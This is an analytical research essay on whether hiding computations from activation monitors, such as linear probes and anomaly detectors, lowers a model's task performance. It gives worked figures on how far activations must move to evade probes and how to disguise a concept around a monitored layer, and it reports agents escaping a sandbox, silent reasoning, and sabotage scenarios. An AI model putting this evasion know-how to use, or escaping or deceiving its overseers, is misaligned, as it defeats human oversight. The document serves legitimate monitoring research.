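A linear probe constrains an activation in only one direction, whereas an anomaly detector limits its total displacement by flagging activations that are too far from ordinary ones. Suppose harmless activations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each of 4,096 directions. Their squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean averages 4,096, and the 95th percentile is about 4,245. Displacing them by rσ adds r² on average. A detector with its threshold at the 95th percentile would therefore flag about half of activations displaced by 12σ and practically all of those displaced by 64σ. This rules out alternatives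 with a large random component that the model ignores, but an attacker can shrink that component without changing the model's behavior.

The detector matters more when the attacker also has to fool a probe. Suppose harmful behavior requires a shift of 5σ along a direction that the later layers use, and the probe's direction is at an angle φ to it. As in the toy model, the attacker must also move the activations perpendicular to the direction the later layers use to evade the probe, so the total displacement is 5σ/sin φ.

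| Angle between probe and used direction | Total displacement | Share flagged by the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 5σ | 9% |
| 30° | 10σ | 30% |
| 20° | 14.6σ | 75% |
| 10° | 28.8σ | nearly 100% |

The detector also flags 5% of harmless activations, so at 90° it adds little. It is most useful when the probe's direction is nearly right, because an activation must then move far from the original to evade the probe. Without the probe, the detector would miss most ordinary harmful activations in this example, since a shift of 5σ adds only 25 to a squared distance that averages 4,096.

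A detector that measures fewer dimensions is more sensitive to movement within them. With 10 dimensions, it flags half of activations displaced by about 3σ, but it misses any movement outside those dimensions. *In-Distribution Steering* reduces activations to their main directions of variation before measuring distance. In GPT-2's last layer, two directions account for 90% of the variance but have almost no effect on the output, so a detector that kept only those two would miss nearly everything the model uses.

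Mahalanobis distance also reflects only the mean and covariance of ordinary activations. *Genesis Steering* (2026) assumes that activations at the same Mahalanobis distance are equally common, but Finlayson and colleagues could distinguish real activations from random ones with the same mean and covariance. Real activations usually grew longer as they passed through a layer, while the random ones often shrank. At the best layer, this difference separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.965 to 0.997, depending on the model. The difference faded over later layers as the random activations began to behave more like real ones. A detector that compared lengths before and after a layer might therefore catch alternatives that pass a Mahalanobis test, if it measured them early enough. The experiment did not include activations optimized to evade detection, and an attacker could search for alternatives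 that also grow normally.

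## What relocation costs on demanding tasks

Bailey and colleagues found that evading monitors lowered a model's performance on a complex task, writing SQL queries. This is only one kind of task, so the result doesn't show how the loss changes with difficulty, whether it is similar on other demanding tasks, or what causes it. Work on concept erasure and small networks suggests that the trace a monitor detects may share directions with a feature the task requires, or that the network may have too little spare capacity for another encoding. The loss is hardest to avoid when the task requires the monitored concept itself.

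### Removing one of two overlapping features

Suppose a behavior needs feature A, and a monitor reads feature B, whose direction overlaps with A's. Let u and v be unit vectors for A and B, and let ρ be the cosine between them. A linear map P that hides B without harming A must satisfy Pu = u and Pv = 0. Samanta and colleagues proved that any such map lengthens some activation by a factor of at least

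1/√(1 − ρ²)

This follows from splitting u into a part along v and a part at right angles to it, u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) s, where s is a unit vector. P removes the part along v but leaves u unchanged, so u = √(1 − ρ²) Ps, and the length of Ps must be 1/√(1 − ρ²). Only the part of A that lies outside B survives, and P has to stretch that part to restore A's full length.

Stretching makes the reading of A less accurate if anything else varies along s, because P adds that variation to the reading. The last column of the table gives the noise in the reading when A has size 1 and the noise along s has a standard deviation of 0.1.

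| Cosine ρ | Angle | Minimum amplification | Noise added to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 7.1 | 0.71 |

The same factor determines how far an activation must move to evade a probe whose direction is at an angle φ to the direction later layers use, since sin φ = √(1 − ρ²).

A partial edit needs less stretching. If P lengthens no activation by more than a factor of K, changes A by at most δ and leaves at most ε of B, then

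δ + |ρ|ε ≥ 1 − K√(1 − ρ²)

When the cosine is 0.9 and P cannot stretch vectors (K = 1), the right side is 0.56. Removing B completely then changes A by at least 56% of its length, and keeping A exact leaves at least 63% of B. If P can double lengths (K = 2), removing B completely may change A by as little as 13%.

Samanta and colleagues measured the damage only for exactly opposite directions (ρ = −1). Deleting B's direction more than doubled the network's error on A, and LEACE did nearly as much damage. Deleting B's direction raised the average error on the other fourteen features, which overlapped with B only partly, by just 14% or so. These results don't show how damage grows as the cosine rises from 0 to 1.

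The bound also applies only to a linear edit of existing activations. Retraining can make other changes, such as moving A to a different direction. When the researchers suppressed B and let the whole network adapt, the average error on the fifteen other outputs fell from 0.0228 to 0.0152, compared with 0.0165 in networks trained the same way without suppression. Suppressing B therefore slightly helped the other outputs, probably by freeing space. But the network no longer needed B, whereas a model with a hidden computation has to keep using it.

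### Related concepts in image generators

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) tested image generators on concepts that partly overlap. It compared 13 methods for making a model stop drawing one concept, such as horses, while it continues to draw related ones, such as donkeys. Evading a monitor is a similar problem, because the model has to remove the monitored trace (the horse) and keep whatever else the behavior needs (the donkey).

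The researchers estimated the overlap κ as the share of a concept's activations that lie close to activations for related concepts. They proved that erasing the concept moves activations for other concepts by an average distance of at least

κ(1 − ε)/L

ε is the highest remaining chance that the model draws the erased concept, and L is the most that this chance can change per unit of movement. Doubling the overlap therefore doubles the minimum movement. One assumption of the proof is that erasure moves all of the concept's activations at least a certain distance.

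A rotation can move every activation without any loss of performance, so a minimum movement does not imply a minimum loss. In experiments with STEREO, one of the most thorough erasure methods, activations for related concepts moved about three times as far when the erased concept was cats (overlap κ = 0.77) as when it was castles (κ = 0.27). But the model's score for drawing the related concepts was only slightly lower, at 28 for cats and 32 for castles, on a scale where the unedited model scores 100. When the erased concept was dogs (κ = 0.89), the score was 2.

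On average across five concepts, no method both stopped more than 90% of direct requests from producing the concept and scored above 80 on related concepts. Wang and colleagues then tested four methods on five more concepts, with overlaps from 0.37 to 0.83. The average score fell only from 65.0 to 58.8 as overlap increased, so overlap seems to explain only part of the damage. They did not test harmful concepts.

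### Whether harder tasks leave fewer alternatives

If a network has barely enough capacity for its tasks, adding a second encoding displaces something else. This suggests that demanding tasks should leave fewer ways to represent the same computation. Méloux and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training small networks, with three neurons in each hidden layer, on one to six logic gates at once. The number of valid explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, but the changes beyond four were not statistically significant.

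The plateau may reflect the choice of tasks. Every logic gate with two inputs, a and b, is a weighted sum of a, b, their product ab and a constant. XOR, for example, is a + b − 2ab. Once a network has computed enough gates to supply those values, further gates need hardly any new computation. A more varied set of tasks might have kept reducing the number of explanations.

The result gives only limited support to the claim that harder tasks leave fewer alternatives. Most of the explanations are different descriptions of the same weights, so a drop in their number doesn't mean an equal drop in the places a computation could go. The researchers also counted only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network, so they would have missed any that used more than 70% of it. Learning several easy gates at once is also different from learning one hard task with many dependent steps.

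In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) varied difficulty more directly. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, including one in which a network has to remember the latest signal on each of several channels. Adding channels made separately trained networks more alike in how their activity changed from moment to moment, but less alike in their weights. Lengthening the delay in a memory task had the same two effects.

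However, the similarity measure for these dynamics ignores rotations, so two networks could count as identical even if a fixed probe that worked on one failed on the other. Huang and colleagues also compared the representations themselves and found that task difficulty did not constrain them in the same way. Their results therefore support the view that hard tasks limit how a network computes, but provide less evidence about which directions it uses.

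Huang and colleagues found that larger networks were more alike in both dynamics and weights. Méloux and colleagues found that wider networks have more explanations, but they counted explanations within one network, whereas Huang and colleagues compared solutions from separate training runs. A large network may have many possible solutions even if ordinary training usually finds similar ones.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved that sufficiently hard tasks leave few solutions under certain conditions. Suppose affine maps relate the activations of two networks at two adjacent layers. Let d be the width of the first of these layers, and let m be the fewest neurons in that layer with which a network of the same design can solve the task. Then at least a fraction m/d of the layer's neurons match one to one between the networks, apart from their scale. The guarantee is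 weaker when the layer has spare capacity. If the task needs 900 of 1,000 neurons, at least 90% must match, but if it needs only 300, the guaranteed share falls to 30%.

Another theorem shows that agreement at the last layer implies agreement at earlier layers, provided the networks have no redundant neurons. Yamins and Nayebi also found that, in transformers, these results match individual neurons inside the MLP blocks but match the residual streams only up to an affine map. The residual stream's individual coordinates can therefore differ between networks, so an operator could need to refit a linear probe on it even for a hard task.

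Spare capacity depends on the task as well as the size of the network. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) trained student networks of different widths to imitate a teacher of fixed width. They then counted how many directions in weight space they had to keep to recover most of a student's performance. Each additional neuron added 21 weights to the student. It also added about 10.8 required directions while the student was narrower than the teacher, but only about 1.7 beyond the teacher's width.

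On a standard set of handwritten digits, by contrast, the number of important directions kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Extra width is therefore not always spare capacity, although the important directions remained a small fraction of the total. Because these directions are in weight space, their number indicates how freely training could rearrange a network. It does not measure how many activations could hide a computation.

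An unusual representation does not always reduce performance. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains a series of networks and penalizes each one if earlier networks' activity can linearly predict its own. The resulting networks encoded the task's variables more nonlinearly and tended to keep information in directions that changed over time, which a fixed probe would have trouble following. Yet some of these networks did better than ordinary ones under difficult conditions outside the training data. The tasks were standard ones from neuroscience and much simpler than writing software.

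### When the task needs the monitored concept

Research on fairness gives a more exact account of what happens when a network removes information that its task needs. The aim of a fair representation is to prevent later decisions from depending on a person's group, such as their gender. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, considered a yes-or-no decision and two groups in which the correct answer is "yes" at rates p₀ and p₁. They proved that if the predictions do not depend on the group, then

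error₀ + error₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

where error₀ and error₁ are the error rates in the two groups. If the representation contains no information about the group, no prediction based on it alone can depend on the group, so the bound applies.

For a monitor, the two groups can be harmful and harmless requests. Suppose a model that writes software must decide whether a program needs a network connection, and the correct answer is "yes" for 80% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones. If the model decides only from an activation that contains no information about harmfulness, it has to answer "yes" equally often in both groups. Answering "yes" 55% of the time, for example, makes it wrong on at least 25% of the requests in each group. The table gives the minimum errors for three rates of answering "yes", including the overall error if 1% of requests are harmful.

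| Rate of "yes" answers | Error on harmful requests | Error on harmless requests | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 55% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 80% | 0% | 50% | 49.5% |

The theorem sets a minimum for the sum of the two error rates but doesn't determine how that sum is split between the groups. Training on ordinary requests would favor the first row, where the model handles harmless requests perfectly and gets half of the harmful ones wrong. Zhao and Gordon make the same point about minority groups, whose error rate can be high while the overall error rate stays low. An attacker who cares only about harmful requests would prefer the last row, where the model makes no errors on them, but users would probably notice that it gets half of its ordinary decisions wrong.

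The bound is zero if the correct answer is "yes" equally often in both groups. It is largest when the decision and the concept coincide, and the two error rates then add up to at least 100%. In that case, the model does no better than if it always gave the same answer.

The minimum error is lower when hiding is only partial. If the best possible probe is right 60% of the time on an even mix of harmful and harmless activations, the rate of "yes" answers can differ by up to 20 percentage points between the groups. By the argument behind the theorem, the minimum sum of the errors in the example then falls from 50 to 30 percentage points. If the best probe is right 75% of the time, the minimum is zero.

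The bound is relevant to monitoring only if two conditions hold:

- The activation must hide the concept from every possible probe. A code that stores harmfulness in the product of two signs keeps all the information, so the theorem forces no errors.
- The decision must depend only on the activation that hides the concept. In a transformer, attention can bring in information from other token positions after the monitored layer, so hiding the concept at one position does not remove it from the rest of the computation.

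*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) measures the loss in bits instead of errors. Let X be the original activation, A the concept and Z the erased version. The paper proves that if Z contains no information about A, then Z retains at most H(X|A) bits of information about X, where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known.

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely activations, half harmful and half harmless. Identifying one of them takes 10 bits. An erasure method could pair each harmful activation with a harmless one and keep only the number of the pair. There are 512 pairs, so Z retains 9 bits, the most it can retain without revealing anything about harmfulness. If Z has to retain 9.4 bits, it must reveal at least 0.4 bits about harmfulness. For some distributions of activations, no erasure method can reach the limit.

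In this example, perfect erasure removes only a tenth of the information, but the loss of performance depends on how the task uses the missing bit. If the next step depends only on whether the request is harmful, the model has to guess. Performance doesn't change if the next step needs only the programming language, which is the same for both members of every pair.

### Zero, small and large costs

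These results suggest when a cost would be zero, small or large.

| Situation | Likely cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An exact rotation, with a fixed probe | Zero | Every output probability stays the same |
| A simple behavior in a model with spare capacity | Small | Little-used directions can hold another encoding |
| A concept that many later steps use, with monitors at many layers | Large | Many steps have to work with a disguised concept |

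The rotation doesn't affect task performance, but it evades only a fixed probe. To evade a refitted linear probe, the model needs an encoding that is not linearly readable, and its later layers then need extra computation to use it. Evasion can also have almost no effect on performance when a probe relies on a correlate that the model hardly uses.

A simple behavior has few steps that depend on one another, so it can often start at a different layer, and it may need only a few directions. A fixed response to a secret trigger is a plausible example. Relocating the behavior would reduce performance more if the new directions overlapped with features that other tasks use, or if the network had no spare capacity.

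If the monitor reads only one layer, the model can disguise a concept just before that layer and decode it just afterwards. The number of later steps that use the concept then matters less, because the model has to disguise and decode it only once. If monitors read many layers, the model has to keep the concept disguised while using it.

The sign-product code gives an idea of the price. Suppose m is again 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and c is 1 or −1 depending on some other condition. One neuron can detect when both are 1 by computing

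ReLU(m + c − 1)

If the model stores m as a product of two signs, the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) stand for a harmful request, and the simplest circuit needs one neuron for each pair. With a product of five signs, 16 combinations stand for a harmful request, so the same design needs 16 neurons. Designs with fewer neurons may exist, but every step that uses the concept would need such a circuit.

A few extra neurons would hardly matter in a large model, but small errors can accumulate. Suppose each use of the disguised concept adds a 1% chance of failure. A behavior that uses it once would still succeed 99% of the time, and the drop would be hard to detect. With 50 uses, the success rate would fall to 61%, if the errors are independent and the model cannot correct them. If the chance of failure were 0.1% per use, the behavior would still succeed 95% of the time after 50 uses.

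A demanding task could therefore reveal an impairment that is also present in simple tasks but too small to detect there. The SQL finding fits this explanation, but a lack of spare capacity or damage to overlapping features could also explain it. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by varying how often a task uses the monitored concept while keeping its length and overall difficulty the same. Accumulating errors would lower performance as the number of uses rose, even in a model with plenty of spare capacity.

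## Whether the cost limits evasion

If hiding a computation lowers a model's performance, that loss might be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The most dangerous acts are demanding.
2. Demanding work depends on the concepts that a monitor reads.
3. Hiding those concepts lowers performance.
4. Neither further training nor a more capable model makes up for the loss.

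If all four are true and the loss is large enough, a model cannot both hide from the monitor and carry out the most dangerous acts.

### How demanding dangerous acts are

Breaking into a company's network usually takes a long time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, spent five months building a simulated network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. The later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, but its median run took about 15 hours.

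Long tasks also give monitors more time. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later replayed the activity through a new monitoring system whose first layer uses activation probes. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The agents were not trying to evade this system, so the replay doesn't show how well it would withstand evasion.

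Other dangerous acts are short. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and colleagues measured what models can do without a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes before it answers. GPT-5.5 correctly answered half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. The researchers think this may be enough for single decisions, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not for complex long-term plans to gain power.

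A model in a position of trust can do great harm with a single decision. For example, a model that reviews code for a bank only has to approve one bad change. Even when the work is demanding, a model may not need to hide most of it. A model that sabotages a research project could do nearly all of the research openly and conceal only the decision to spoil the result.

The premise is therefore most plausible when most of an act's steps serve the harmful goal. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes AISI tests with simulated sandboxes in which a monitor caught almost all escapes that needed the most complex actions. In the weakest sandbox, though, recent models evaded the monitor more often than earlier ones did.

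### Whether the work needs the monitored concept

Hiding a concept from a monitor reduces a model's performance only if the task uses that concept. Long-running deception is a favorable case for monitoring because the monitor can read concepts that the plan requires. To deceive a reviewer for a week, a model has to keep track of what the reviewer knows, what it has already told the reviewer and which evidence contradicts what it said.

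Hacking is a less favorable case. The code that breaks into a network can be the same whether or not the owner has agreed to a security test, and only the lack of permission makes it harmful. Both cases involve concepts such as passwords and software flaws, so a probe for those concepts would also flag legitimate work. In terms of Zhao and Gordon's bound, the correct answers to the technical questions are the same in both groups, so hiding the lack of permission need not cause any errors.

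A developer therefore has to make a trade-off, because the concepts that a harmful task needs most are often common in harmless work too, while the task may easily do without those that identify harm. Deception may be an exception, because few harmless tasks outside games, fiction and negotiation require a model to track what someone else must not find out.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) draws a related distinction between monitoring written reasoning for why a model gave an answer and monitoring it for the steps that led to the answer. It also treats the need for written reasoning as a matter of degree. A model might have to write out its calculations but not its reasons for doing them, so a monitor could miss the motive even on a task that the model can't solve without writing.

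### What a small loss does to a long task

Bailey and colleagues' SQL result shows that evasion can lower a model's performance. Whether a drop in performance prevents a harmful act depends on how many steps the act has and how many times the model can try. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a harmful task has 50 steps, all of which must succeed. The model completes each step 98% of the time, or 95% of the time if it disguises its activations. If the steps are independent, its chances of completing the task are

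without the disguise: 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

with the disguise: 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

A loss of three percentage points per step therefore removes almost four-fifths of the successes. But if the model can make ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once with the disguise is

1 − (1 − 0.077)¹⁰ ≈ 55%

Each disguised attempt also gives the monitor another chance to detect the evasion. Suppose the monitor has a fixed probability of catching each attempt before it can succeed, and the first catch prevents any further attempts.

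| Chance of catching each attempt | Model succeeds within ten attempts | Monitor catches it first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 0% |
| 10% | 35% | 50% |
| 30% | 15% | 84% |
| 50% | 7% | 93% |

Whether the disguise helps the model depends on how well the monitor catches undisguised attempts. If the monitor catches 90% of undisguised attempts and 10% of disguised ones, the model has a 4% chance of success with ten undisguised attempts and a 35% chance with ten disguised ones, so the disguise helps despite the loss in performance. If the monitor catches only 30% of undisguised attempts, the chance of success without the disguise is 46%, and the model does better without it.

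Attempts can be cheap, since the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's simulated network cost $168, and ten would cost about $1,700. But in a real network, a failed attempt might alert the owner or close the route, so later attempts would not be independent. With only one attempt, the chance of success stays at 8%.

The model can also retry single steps, and a long task magnifies a small loss only if the model can't correct its errors. If it always notices a failed step and can repeat it once, the failure rate per step falls from 5% to 0.25% with the disguise and from 2% to 0.04% without it. The chance of completing all 50 steps is then 88% with the disguise and 98% without it.

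The chance of detection also grows with the number of steps. A 1% chance at each step becomes 39% over 50 steps and more than 99% over 500. But false alarms accumulate in the same way, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of steps would flag 39% of harmless 50-step tasks. The operator would have to raise the threshold, which would also lower the chance of detecting harm.

### Whether training removes the loss

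In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that trained models could evade some activation monitors, while monitors that take in the whole answer remained effective. The latter result is encouraging, but failing to find an easy way to evade a monitor does not prove that none exists. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments, misalignment returned under longer training despite a penalty on the features that usually controlled it. An attacker may therefore need little more than extra training time to overcome an obstacle that seems firm after a short run.

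Theory doesn't guarantee a permanent loss of performance either. Zhao and Gordon's bound doesn't imply any errors when a disguise defeats only one kind of probe and keeps all the information. Any loss then occurs because the disguised concept is harder to use, and training might make it easier.

Defenders can also use training, both to refit their probes and to make the model easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a chain of thought for containing information about the model's own output. The method needs no labels or monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy a particular monitor. It made three models with degraded chains of thought easier to monitor. In models whose chains of thought had not been degraded, it made both text monitors and probes better at predicting unsafe responses. These results don't establish whether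 the improvement would survive further training aimed at evasion.

### Whether a more capable model absorbs the loss

In the invented example, the disguise raised the failure rate per step from 2% to 5%. If a stronger model fails on only 0.5% of undisguised steps, the disguise might still add three percentage points to the rate, or it might still multiply it by 2.5.

| Model | 50 steps without the disguise | 50 steps with the disguise |
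|---|---|---|
| Original | 36% | 8% |
| Stronger, same added failures | 78% | 17% |
| Stronger, same multiple of failures | 78% | 53% |

If the multiple stays the same, the stronger model does better with the disguise than the original model did without it, but it still fails most long tasks if the added failures stay the same instead. Actual gains in ability can be large enough to outweigh a considerable loss. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's simulated network and GPT-6.2 Astra always did, so a version of the newer model that failed half the time would still do far better than the older one.

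There is little direct evidence of how the performance lost by disguising activations changes with scale. The closest measured parallel is the need to reason in visible text. A model that skips its chain of thought leaves less text for a monitor to check, but it usually does worse on hard problems.

That cost has fallen quickly. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) warned that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and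 colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some changes were happening faster than they had expected.

Ward and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks that models can complete without written reasoning has doubled about every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). At 373 days per doubling, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take nearly three years. The comparison is rough because their estimate covers 43 benchmarks in many fields, while AISI's figures cover only mathematics.

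In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) trace part of the trend to pretraining. Models reasoned better without written steps when the base model had lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error). *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also collects evidence of a strong correlation. Developers lower perplexity to make models more capable in general, and the ability to reason without written steps is a by-product.

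Some changes in architecture have the same effect. A looped transformer, for example, passes activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token, so it can do more dependent steps between tokens than its depth would otherwise allow. According to press reports that draganover cites, GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer.

Models have also gained control over the reasoning they do write. In March 2026, OpenAI described their poor control as good news for monitoring. When its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about that reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word, 0.3% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. Later figures in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, were 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9%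 for GPT-6 Astra.

Demanding tasks still limit models' control over their written reasoning. In the March study, longer reasoning and harder tasks both reduced this control, and AISI found that recent models struggled to keep a topic out of reasoning that ran to tens of thousands of words. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports no evidence of reasoning concealed within unrelated text and suggests that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. The Russian business magazine Инк, describing the study by Wang, Low and colleagues, reports that control over written reasoning did not always help models avoid monitors. For written reasoning, the hopeful argument that difficulty limits evasion still holds for the hardest tasks, but it covers a shrinking range of tasks.

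### Why activations may be different

Reasoning that a model doesn't write out must still take place in its activations. The trend away from written reasoning therefore weakens text monitors but could give activation monitors more to read. In a looped transformer, for example, a monitor could read the residual stream on every pass.

The training incentives for silent reasoning and for disguising activations also differ. As ordinary training improves text prediction, written reasoning steps become less necessary and easier to skip. Ordinary training doesn't similarly push activations to become unreadable to a probe, unless developers train against the probe or repeatedly select models that set off fewer alarms. So the fact that silent reasoning is getting easier is weak evidence that disguising activations is too.

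Other differences favor evasion. Larger models may have more room for alternative encodings, as the slower decline of refusal cones in larger Qwen models suggests. A probe usually needs labelled examples of each concept, whereas a text monitor can often follow reasoning about an unfamiliar subject because words have shared meanings. If models reason for longer between tokens, they may rely on intermediate concepts that nobody has labelled.

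### The measurement that would decide the matter

To settle this, researchers would need to measure how much performance a model loses by evading a monitor after both sides have retrained, and how that loss varies with task difficulty, model size and breadth of monitoring. They could train a model to hide a harmless stand-in behavior and compare it with a copy that received the same amount of training without a monitor. The comparison would separate the performance lost to hiding from the side effects of extra training. The monitor's operators would refit their probes to the changed activations, the model would train against the new probes, and the cycle would continue until neither side gained much. Researchers would have to keep the false alarm rate fixed throughout, since a monitor can always catch more by flagging more harmless activity.

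The hopeful argument would gain strong support if the loss grew with task difficulty and did not shrink in larger models. If larger models lost less on the same tasks, the loss would protect only against models below a certain level of ability. Varying the number of layers and token positions monitored would show whether broader monitoring raises the loss or whether one disguise works against all of them. The contribution of other monitors would also matter, because OpenAI's system follows its probes with models that review reasoning and tool use.

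Even the difficulty axis alone is hard to measure. In early work, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found no convincing correlation between how long a task takes a person and how easy the model's behavior is to monitor. METR attributes this to limitations of its setup, including a small and uniform set of tasks, so a study of activation monitors would need many varied tasks at each level of difficulty.
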